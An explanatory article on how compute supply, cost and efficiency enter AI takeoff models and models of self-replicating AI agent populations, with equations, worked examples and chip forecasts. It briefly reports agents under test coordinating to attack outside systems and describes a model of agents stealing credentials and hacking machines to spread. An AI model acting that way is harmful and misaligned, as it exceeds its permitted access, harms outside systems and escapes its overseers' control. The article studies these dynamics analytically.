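# How compute costs and availability are modelled in AI takeoff and self-replication models

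## Where compute enters takeoff and self-replication models

Modern AI systems run on specialised chips, whose supply limits how fast developers can improve the systems and how many can work at once. Takeoff models estimate how fast AI could improve once AI systems do much of the research behind their own successors. Self-replication models estimate whether a population of AI agents (systems that pursue tasks on their own, with access to software tools) would grow or die out if its members could set up more agents. Both kinds of mathematical model require assumptions about how much computing hardware there is, what it costs and what it can do.

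The idea behind takeoff models dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Formal models came much later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts Tom Davidson's 2023 work among the foundations of the field. Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model, published by the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Takeoff loosely means the period in which AI goes from assisting AI research to far exceeding human ability. To make it measurable, Davidson defined it as the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. The median takeoff across the simulations was about three years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth above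 12.5.

By Davidson's definition, AI can "readily automate" a task only if it can do the task and there are enough chips to run the AI workers needed to replace the people now doing it. Chips also affect the model in two other ways. The size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do at all, and a shortage of chips for testing research ideas can slow software progress.

The main example of a self-replication model is *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), which adapts population equations from ecology to agents that steal access credentials or break into computers and then deploy more agents. An incident in the summer of 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI coordinated over a message board and attacked outside systems, partly motivated the paper. A "unit" in the model is an active AI system with its model, tools, memory and resource budget. A hacked machine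 counts towards the population only once it runs a working system that can help add more units. Units drop out when their budgets run out, their access lapses or somebody shuts them down, and the population grows if additions outpace losses. Compute plays a much smaller part than in Davidson's model. It is an item in each unit's budget, and the basic equations assume that the supply does not run short over the range of population sizes considered. Crawley and Tanaka describe their theory as a toy meant to make assumptions explicit rather than to predict real populations.

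### Measuring compute

Compute, written as C in the formulas below, is hardware's capacity to carry out AI calculations. The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Because the totals are unwieldy, researchers usually convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same arithmetic speed. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

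The conversion to H100-equivalents depends on which arithmetic one counts, because chips work faster on less precise numbers. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, uses a measure that multiplies the number of operations by their precision. The choice usually makes little difference because peak speed tends to fall in proportion as precision rises. A more serious weakness is that both measures use speeds from specification sheets, which Epoch AI warns can differ from real performance.

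Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents of compute available at the end of 2025, compared with 1.19 million for Anthropic and just under a million for Meta's frontier laboratory. These estimates have wide error bars, from 0.84 to 1.72 million for Anthropic. OpenAI's capacity had grown about seventeenfold in two years.

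Developers use these chips to train models (training compute), to test research ideas (experimental compute), and to run finished models for customers or for their own research (inference compute). Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final training runs for released models accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The shares at two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research work. The shares of FLOP may differ from these shares of spending because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

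Chips are only half of the matter, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is how much AI work or capability a unit of compute yields. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

effective compute = A × C

In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software achieves what ten FLOP achieved with 2020 software, so A has risen tenfold and a developer with the same chips has ten times the effective compute. Real gains can be larger. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on its basic measure of text prediction fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A gain on that one old benchmark may not carry over to everything a current model does.

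### The growth equation

Most of the argument about takeoff concerns how strongly one quantity responds to another. Economists measure this with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If research output rises with the square root of the number of researchers, the elasticity is 0.5, and doubling the number of researchers multiplies output by about 1.41. With an elasticity of 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles output.

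The usual starting point for takeoff models is an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency improves. L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures duplicated effort. Twice as many people working at the same time will partly repeat one another's work and get in one another's way, so research speeds up by a factor of 2^λ; at λ = 0.7, that is about 1.6. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Its effect is easiest to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

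(dA/dt)/A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If labour is fixed and β is above zero, each doubling of A divides its growth rate by 2^β. A research field with a constant staff therefore slows down, and steady exponential progress requires a constantly growing workforce, which in Jones's account came from population growth.

Compute comes in when AI does the research. The workforce then consists of copies, where a copy is one running instance of a model doing work, and its size depends on how many chips there are and how efficiently the model runs on them. Following recent models, Ord sets L = C × A and substitutes:

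dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Better algorithms now enlarge the workforce that looks for better algorithms. If λ exceeds β, the exponent on A is greater than 1 and progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of hardware. This self-sustaining acceleration is called a software intelligence explosion. The case for holding hardware fixed rests on timing. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

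Labour is proportional to the number of chips, C, but research speed is proportional to C^λ. When copies duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1, so even here doubling the chips less than doubles research speed.

Ord notes that, because A stands for efficiency, the equation describes an acceleration in the amount of AI labour, and that calling this an intelligence explosion is strictly speaking a mistake. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly criticises the standard models for adding up research in efficiency units, which treats more copies and more capable copies as the same thing.

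### Three simplifying assumptions

Three assumptions about compute recur in this literature, often without a separate defence.

- **Proportional compute:** twice the compute gives twice the AI labour.
- **Constant cost:** one more copy costs the same however many are already running.
- **Fungible compute:** any unit of compute can replace any other, whatever the chip or the task.

The relation L = C × A expresses the assumption of proportional compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same assumption in its baseline, where a developer uses all additional inference compute to run more AIs, though it allows that the developer could instead run fewer, smarter models or let each one reason for longer. Davidson's formula for the largest training run, which multiplies software quality by FLOP per dollar and by dollars spent, assumes constant cost. FLOP per dollar improves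 over the years, but at any given moment twice the money buys twice the FLOP, however large the order. A total in H100-equivalents assumes fungible compute, because it adds up chips of different designs without accounting for which jobs they suit.

The three assumptions are appealing because they simplify the model. If one copy needs compute c and a unit of compute has price p, a developer with compute C can run N = C/c copies at a cost of p × c each, and nothing else about the hardware matters. The growth equation can still be solved by hand, and public estimates exist for its one hardware input. The assumptions are also reasonable over a small enough range. A buyer who rents a few hundred chips will hardly move the market price, and the chips that trained a model can afterwards run it. Takeoff models apply the assumptions to changes of a hundredfold or more, where they have much less support.

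### How many copies a fleet can run

An illustrative example makes these quantities concrete. Take a fleet of one million chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and each achieving 40% of that peak in practice. The fleet runs a model with 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Each copy writes 40 tokens a second. (A token is a word or a piece of one, so this comes to perhaps 30 words a second.)

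Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, counts two FLOP per parameter for every token, in effect one multiplication and one addition. A copy therefore needs

2 × (2 × 10^11 parameters) × 40 tokens per second = 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s

A chip delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, enough to run 25 copies of the AI, so a fleet of one million chips can run 25 million. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, each copy costs $0.08 an hour and the whole fleet costs $2 million an hour, or about $17.5 billion a year.

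The inputs are all realistic. A million chips is roughly what Meta's frontier laboratory had at the end of 2025. Dean gives the H100 a speed of 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and assumes 40% utilisation when converting chips into FLOP. The $2 figure is Erdil's. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of a one-year H100 rental contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. At prices in that range, a copy costs between 7 and 9 cents an hour.

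Utilisation is the less certain number. Denain and Wu assume only 15 to 35% for the main stage of training, and less for stages in which the model mostly generates text, because inference keeps the arithmetic units less busy. At 10%, the same chip would run about six copies, at $0.32 an hour each. The example also counts only arithmetic, although the time a chip takes to read the model's parameters from memory can be the tighter limit. The figure of 25 million copies is therefore best read as generous. It also leaves no chips for training, experiments or paying customers. With 6% of the fleet, the share Dean expects a leading developer to devote to AI researchers in late 2027, the figure falls to 1.5 million.

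Published estimates are of a similar order. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a model could run "millions" of copies of it. The paper adds that a model needing a hundred times as much inference per task could take on only 1% as many tasks at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer's compute could run AI systems equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's.

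The researcher Ryan Greenblatt based a per-chip estimate on the human brain instead of a model's size. Greenblatt supposed that a brain performs perhaps 10^14 FLOP/s, so an H100 at 10^15 FLOP/s could run about ten human-equivalents. If the chip costs $2 an hour, each would cost $0.20 an hour. That calculation uses the chip's peak speed. At 40% utilisation, the chip could run four, compared with 25 copies in the example, because the example uses 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s per copy instead of 10^14.

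The brain figure is very uncertain, and Greenblatt did not treat it as a lower limit on the compute AI would need. He thought AI might be anywhere from a hundred to ten million times more efficient than the brain at work such as coding and engineering. An illustrative factor of ten thousand would put 100,000 human-equivalents on one H100. Greenblatt was counting workers as able as a person, whereas the 25 copies are only the number of text streams a chip can sustain, and how much research each would do depends on the model.

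## Does twice the compute give twice the AI labour?

Knowing how many copies a fleet can run is not enough to predict how fast research will go. Takeoff models bridge the gap with four premises, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write out explicitly:

1. Each copy needs a fixed amount of compute, c.
2. The number of copies is therefore N = A × C / c, where C is the inference compute available for research.
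3. Each copy does the work of one researcher, so total labour is L = H + N, where H is the number of human researchers.
4. More labour speeds up progress, though less than proportionally if researchers duplicate one another's work.

If copies far outnumber people, H hardly matters. If we also choose the unit of labour so that c equals 1, we get L = C × A, the relation in Ord's model. Labour is proportional to compute only if c stays the same as the number of copies grows and their work adds up like that of identical workers.

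### The compute each copy needs

For one model at one setting, a fixed c follows almost directly, because twice the chips run twice the copies. But developers with more chips also tend to train bigger models. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) applies a rule, published by DeepMind researchers in 2022, that extra training compute is best used to enlarge the model and its training data in equal proportion. Multiplying training compute by Z then makes the model √Z times larger, and each copy needs √Z times as much compute to run. A developer that doubles both its fleet and its training compute can therefore run only 1.41 times as many copies. Because each copy is more capable, the number of copies is no longer enough to tell whether labour has grown by more or less than a factor of two.

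The compute per copy also depends on how long the model thinks. Eth and Davidson warn that the first systems able to automate AI research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million running systems would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. Although c would be thousands of times larger, twice the chips would still give twice the labour. This proportionality could fail if a developer uses extra chips to let each copy think for longer, because twice the thinking may not produce work worth twice as much.

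### What more compute does to an explosion

Suppose for now that L = C × A holds. Eth and Davidson illustrate the consequences with a toy model. One AI writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can run two AIs. If each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many papers (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. Progress then accelerates, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

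If the developer has twice the hardware from the start, two AIs write the first two papers in one month, and every later step also takes half as long. The explosion arrives after four months instead of eight. The fizzle also runs twice as fast, but it remains a fizzle because each doubling still takes 1.5 times as long as the last.

Ord's equation for research done by AI gives the same result in general form. With r as a shorthand for the exponent on A, it reads

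dA/dt = δ C^λ A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

The condition for an explosion, λ above β, is then simply that r exceeds 1. Compute does not appear in r, so a larger fleet cannot turn a fizzle into an explosion, nor can a smaller one prevent an explosion. What compute changes is the date. Ord finds the blow-up time, at which A would become infinite, by adding up the time that each small gain in A takes:

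t* = ∫ dA / (δ C^λ A^r), from the starting level A₀ to infinity

For r above 1, this comes to

t* = A₀^(1−r) / [(r − 1) δ C^λ]

The blow-up time is proportional to 1/C^λ. With λ = 0.5, doubling compute divides the time by about 1.41. Halving the time takes four times as much compute, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as much. Doubling compute halves the time only when λ = 1, as in the toy model.

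Suppose r is 1.1 and efficiency initially grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year. The formula for the time to blow-up simplifies to 1/((r − 1) × initial growth rate), which gives ten years. Doubling the compute at λ = 0.5 raises the initial growth rate to 141% and shortens the time to about seven years.

These results hold for a fleet of constant size that does nearly all the research. While people still do much of the research, extra chips also bring forward the point at which AI copies outnumber human researchers. In the model, efficiency becomes infinite at the blow-up time. Ord treats this as a date before which the model must stop describing reality, partly because the time needed to build each successor cannot shrink to zero.

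It is unclear whether r is above 1. Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This ratio is above 1 exactly when r is. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate the ratio at 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, and at 1.26 for computer vision, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09. An earlier estimate from computer chess was 0.83. Ho and Whitfill warn that the underlying data are poor. For instance, counts of papers miss ideas from other fields, and counts of a laboratory's own staff miss research done elsewhere.

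### Duplicated effort among copies

The exponent λ determines how much difference extra compute makes, and there is little evidence about its value. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses 0.6 but says its authors know of no good evidence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.75.

Historical growth data do not help much in estimating λ, because they mostly constrain the ratio of λ to β. A well-known estimate for the American economy from 1930 to 2015 puts β at 3.1 if λ is 1, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* pairs a λ of 0.75 with a β of 2.4. The ratio is close to 0.3 in both cases. The same history could therefore mean that researchers rarely duplicate one another's work and ideas quickly get harder to find, or that there is more duplication and ideas get harder to find more slowly. Which of these is true matters little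 for whether growth explodes, but it matters a lot for how much extra compute changes the timing. Doubling the compute divides the blow-up time by 1.87 if λ is 0.9, but by only 1.23 if λ is 0.3.

Eth and Davidson expect AI copies to waste less effort than people do, since a system could work out a research plan and then duplicate itself to carry it out, and copies could share databases in a way that people cannot share memories. But copies of one model have all had the same training and might tend to try the same ideas, and neither argument gives an estimate of how large its effect would be.

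More fundamentally, λ may not be constant. The growth equation treats it as constant, which implies that a thousandfold increase in copies always multiplies research speed by the same factor, whether the workforce grows from ten to ten thousand or from a million to a billion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* allows that extra researchers would eventually add almost nothing, because progress would have to wait for experiments that can only run one after another.

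Amdahl's law is a standard formula in computer science for this kind of limit. If a share s of a job has to happen in sequence, then N processors speed it up by a factor of 1/(s + (1 − s)/N), which can never exceed 1/s. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the formula to people directing AI agents. In Liang's model, the agents split the routine work, but decisions that need new human judgement have to happen in sequence, and adding agents does not speed them up. The table compares λ = 0.6 with an illustrative case in which 10% of research is sequential.

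| Number of copies | Speed-up with λ = 0.6 | Speed-up with 10% of the work sequential |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 16 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | about 4,000 | 10.0 |

The two formulas give the same answer at about 30 copies, so it would be hard to distinguish them by observing small research teams. At a million copies they differ by a factor of 400. If the sequential limit is real, doubling an already huge workforce achieves almost nothing, even if labour grows in exact proportion to compute. Ho and Whitfill similarly caution against using the growth equation far outside the conditions in which economists have observed it.

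Liang's model provides no evidence for the 10% figure, and it leaves out agents that pursue research without human direction. Amdahl's law also describes how quickly a fixed job can be done, but Liang notes that a larger workforce could instead work on more problems at once, which is useful as long as there are enough independent problems that matter.

### More copies or faster copies

A developer can also use compute to make each copy think faster. For research, this is very different from running more copies, although the formula L = C × A gives the same total labour for 900 copies at human speed as for one copy at 900 times human speed. A researcher who thinks twice as fast can use the result of each step in the next one, whereas two researchers working in parallel have to start without each other's results. The penalty for duplicated effort therefore applies to extra copies but not to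 extra speed.

Forethought compares the effects of more copies and faster thinking for an AI system that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Labour rises 900-fold. The calculation uses λ = 0.6 for the number of copies and raises labour to the power of 0.5, because research needs compute for experiments as well as thinking. Having 30 times as many copies multiplies the pace of software progress by 30^(0.6 × 0.5), or about 2.8, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Together they make progress about 15 times as fast.

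By the same formula, progress would be 7.7 times as fast if all of the 900-fold increase went into extra copies, and 30 times as fast if it all went into speed. At λ = 0.6, a copy that thinks 30 times as fast therefore adds as much to progress as about 290 ordinary copies, although it is usually counted as only 30.

The blow-up time also depends on how the extra compute is used. The factor 1/C^λ applies when it is used to run more copies. If it only made each copy faster, the factor would be 1/C, so doubling the compute would halve the blow-up time. Real fleets will lie somewhere in between, since hardware limits how fast a single copy can run. Faster thinking also doesn't shorten a week-long experiment, so the advantage of speed shrinks as waiting takes up more of the research process.

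### When weak copies do not add up

The premise that each copy does the work of one researcher ignores differences in ability. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, all the AIs are equally productive and improve only by needing less compute to run. For the real world, they count a gain in capability as a doubling of software if it raises the AI's total output as much as doubling the number of copies would.

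Forethought's estimate of returns to research depends heavily on a rough conversion from more capable models to more copies. Forethought starts from an estimate that computer vision software became 1.4 doublings more efficient for each doubling of researchers. It then supposes that developers use each doubling of training efficiency to build a more capable model. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that such a model is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Forethought settles on 2 and, after several other adjustments, arrives at a central estimate of 1.2 for returns to research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Without the conversion, but with the other adjustments, the central estimate would fall from above the threshold to below it, at about 0.6.

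In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI objects to using any such exchange rate for research as a whole. If labour were a single quantity that adds up, enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. By the same reasoning, even many copies of a mediocre model may not match a strong one.

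Tadepalli's alternative divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* (α) is the share of research tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* (ν) is the output that one unit of inference compute yields on those tasks. A fleet with compute C therefore supplies AI labour of X = ν × C, but only for the tasks AI can do. The H human researchers must do the rest.

The tasks complement one another, so that plentiful output on one cannot fully make up for a shortage on another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far it can. Below 1, the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck. If people and compute go where they are most useful, total research output is

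R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This applies as long as α is below X/(H + X). Above that level, people have so few tasks left to themselves that some work on the automated ones too, and output is H + X.

The formula shows when research output is roughly proportional to compute. With σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, and AI labour ten times as large as the human workforce, doubling the compute raises research output by about 83% if AI can do 90% of the tasks. If AI can do only half of them, doubling the compute raises output by 11%, because nearly all the extra labour goes to tasks that were not holding research back. In that case, even unlimited compute would give only about six times the output of the human researchers alone.

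To find out whether progress can feed on itself, Tadepalli ties both quantities to the general level of AI technology, written T here. Efficiency grows in proportion to T^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as T^(−μ). T itself follows the usual growth equation, with research output R in place of labour. An explosion with fixed hardware and a fixed number of people then requires both

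λη > β (efficiency)

and

λμ > (1 − σ)β (capability)

Rapid progress in either AI efficiency or capability cannot compensate for slow progress in the other. If efficiency improves quickly but capability does not, the AI workforce grows without limit, but the tasks still left to humans limit overall progress. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which the activities that improve slowly come to dominate total cost. If capability improves quickly but efficiency does not, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth, because without them the AI workforce has a fixed size and cannot keep up as ideas get harder to find.

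Ord's condition is the special case in which AI can do every task and η = 1. The capability requirement then disappears, and the efficiency requirement becomes λ > β. Accounting for which tasks AI can do therefore adds the capability requirement to the standard model.

### Measuring capability and efficiency

To test the conditions, Tadepalli rewrites each as a rate of return that must exceed 1. Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Capability returns are the number of times the research limit doubles, where that limit is the most research people could do with unlimited AI help on the tasks AI can handle.

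Tadepalli measures efficiency growth by averaging four estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. The average is 0.92 a year in natural-log units, or roughly a 2.5-fold improvement a year. Research staff at leading developers grew by 0.86 in the same units, or about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli relies on time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software rather than more compute. Judging by the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling brings roughly 60% of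 the remaining human-only work within AI's reach. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each drawing the inputs at random from their plausible ranges.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |

Efficiency and capability returns both exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, which therefore ended in an explosion. Only efficiency returns fell short in 37% of draws, only capability returns in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli cautions against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws.

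The speed of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing all five other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The four estimates behind the average show why. The one Tadepalli trusts most is based on falling prices for openly available models on a test of graduate-level science, and used alone it would put efficiency returns at 1.36. The lowest, which would put them at about 0.1, comes from a study that retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. It found that most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 depended on the growing scale of compute. If that is right, the formula L = C × A is wrong to treat A and C as independent,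 and a developer with a fixed fleet of chips would see much slower software progress than the historical record suggests.

The capability estimate has weak points too. The 60% figure is based on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks down to one hour lowers that figure to about 30% and lowers capability returns to about 1.4, which is still above the threshold. No direct estimate of σ exists, so Tadepalli borrows a value from a model of AI and economic growth.

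The model also keeps part of the assumption it was meant to replace. Within a single task, better work still counts as more work, so an AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as an efficient one. Tadepalli finds this more acceptable for one task than for research as a whole, but acknowledges that the assumption rules out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, and in it people always do some share of the tasks.

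The amount of compute appears in neither of Tadepalli's conditions, nor in Ord's r, but it can still affect timing, depending on which return is lower. If the return to efficiency is lower, research output comes to depend on the size of the AI workforce, and the pace of progress rises with C^λ, as in Ord's equation. If the return to capability is lower, output comes to depend on the number of human researchers, and beyond some point extra chips would hardly speed up progress.

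## Fixed, growing or self-financed compute

Ord's formula for the blow-up time assumes a fleet of constant size, but real fleets grow fast. Modellers either hold the stock of chips fixed, let it follow a trend from outside the model, derive it from investment and hardware research, or let AI revenue pay for it. This choice changes when an explosion happens and, if the supply of compute responds to AI progress, can also change whether one happens.

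### A fixed stock of chips

Eth and Davidson hold hardware fixed because they expect it to change too slowly to matter. If software improves a hundredfold in the years it takes better chips to reach data centres, having somewhat more chips makes little difference. Ord makes the same simplification, assuming that compute will grow much more slowly than efficiency once the feedback begins.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and the compute available for experiments each currently grow roughly threefold a year. The case for treating hardware as fixed therefore depends on software improving much faster than compute grows during the explosion, and it weakens the longer the explosion lasts.

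A small extension of Ord's equation shows how short. Suppose compute grows at a continuous rate g, so that C = C₀e^(gt), and let t₀ be the blow-up time for a fleet that stays at C₀. Research speed is proportional to C^λ, so the growing fleet reaches the same point when

∫ e^(λgt) dt = t₀, from 0 to t*

which gives

t* = ln(1 + λ g t₀) / (λ g)

The table uses λ = 0.5 and compute that grows 2.5-fold a year.

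| Blow-up time with a fixed fleet | Blow-up time with a growing fleet |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.8 years |
| 5 years | 2.6 years |
| 2 years | 1.4 years |
| 1 year | 10 months |
| 6 months | 5.4 months |

Ignoring new chips puts the estimate off by less than three weeks for an explosion that would take six months, but by more than six years for one that would take ten years. Holding hardware fixed is a poor approximation for an explosion with r = 1.1 and initial growth of 100% a year, because it belongs in the top row.

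Growing compute also matters if r is below 1. Software progress would then keep slowing on a fixed fleet, but on a growing one the growth rate of A settles at λg/(1 − r). With λ and r both at 0.5, efficiency grows as fast as compute. Software progress would be rapid and steady for as long as the fleet kept growing, and would slow once it stopped.

A different objection is that better algorithms may need more compute before they are any use. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues consider the formula

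capability = min(A, C) × C

where C is training compute. On fixed hardware, better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches C. After that capability stays at C², however good the algorithms get. The historical evidence does suggest that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have looked for algorithms of that kind precisely because compute was growing. If so, they might find a different kind on a fixed fleet, and the past record would be too pessimistic about an explosion without new chips.

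### Growth on an outside trend

A modeller who wants a growing fleet can take its growth rate from a supply forecast. Dean's April 2025 forecast for the AI 2027 scenario multiplies yearly growth in chip efficiency (1.35x) by yearly growth in chip production (1.65x). The result is about 2.23x a year, close to Dean's headline rate of 2.25x.

Chip efficiency here means arithmetic speed per unit of chip area. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin chip, the standard for 2027, to be six times as fast as the H100. But Rubin is about 2.4 times as large, and larger chips use more production capacity. Speed per unit of area therefore rises only 2.5-fold in three years, or 1.35-fold a year, which matches the historical trend.

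AI chip production depends on three inputs: silicon wafers, on which factories print the chips; advanced packaging, which joins each processor to its memory; and high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers build by stacking memory chips. A finished chip needs all three, so the scarcest limits production. Dean expected packaging and memory capacity each to double every year, then divided by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make, which gave production growth of about 1.65-fold a year. Wafers were more plentiful, since in 2023 AI chips took up at most 3% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. Dean expected wafers to become the bottleneck after 2027 and to slow production growth to about 1.25-fold a year. If chip efficiency kept improving at the same rate, annual output in H100-equivalents would then grow about 1.7-fold a year.

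The forecast put the world's stock at 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 40 million at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were in use if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take six.

Extending Epoch AI's figures gives a total stock of about 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, of which about 43 million would be running, assuming a one-quarter lag. The stock tripled in 2025, which implies sales of about 13 million that year. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and at that rate sales in 2026 would be about 33 million. The total stock would then be 2.65 times that of a year earlier, in line with the 2.6-fold annual rise in compute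 capacity that Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026.

| | Dean, April 2025 | Sold, from Epoch AI's figures | Running after a one-quarter lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 8.5 million | about 6.7 million | |
| End of 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million | about 16 million |
| End of 2026 | 40 million | about 53 million (extrapolated) | about 43 million (extrapolated) |

Dean's forecast has held up well if "available" means running, but is about a quarter too low for 2026 if it means sold. The counts also differ slightly in coverage, since Dean includes any chip at least a quarter as efficient as an H100, whereas Epoch AI tracks the five largest chip designers and does not subtract retired chips. Most of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges span a factor of about two, so the difference between 18 and 20 million means little.

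The estimates differ more in their growth rates than in their totals. Dean estimates that the stock of compute roughly doubled in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that it tripled. The totals ended up close partly because Dean started from a higher figure. The growth rate matters more than the total for a takeoff model because an error in it compounds every year.

It is not very stable, either. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, before settling at 2.5-fold. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin sales appear in the data. Supply also varies from quarter to quarter. The TPU chips that Broadcom shipped for Google in the third quarter of 2026 had twice the total computing power of those shipped the quarter before, because there were 65% more of them and they were more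 powerful on average.

Modellers also have to choose whose compute to model. The firm that sets off an intelligence explosion would have only its own compute, and leading developers' compute has been growing faster than the world total. Dean expected the leading company's share of the growing world total to rise, so that its own compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025 and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of that year.

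A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's total only until the developer holds most of that total. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that together hold 20% of the world's compute quadruple their fleets every year while the world's total triples. Their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on they can grow only about as fast as the industry. A model that extends a leading developer's recent growth much beyond that point needs a reason for world production to speed up.

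### Growth through investment and hardware research

One possible reason is AI itself, which could improve chips and make the economy richer. Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model represents this as a cycle. Spending on chips and the current FLOP per dollar determine how much compute there is, and compute and software together determine which tasks AI can do. AI then takes over those tasks in the wider economy and in hardware and software research. More research raises FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, a larger economy has more money to spend on chips, and the cycle repeats. Davidson set the growth rate of spending as an input, rather than deriving it from investors' choices, and made it faster once AI's economic potential had become clear.

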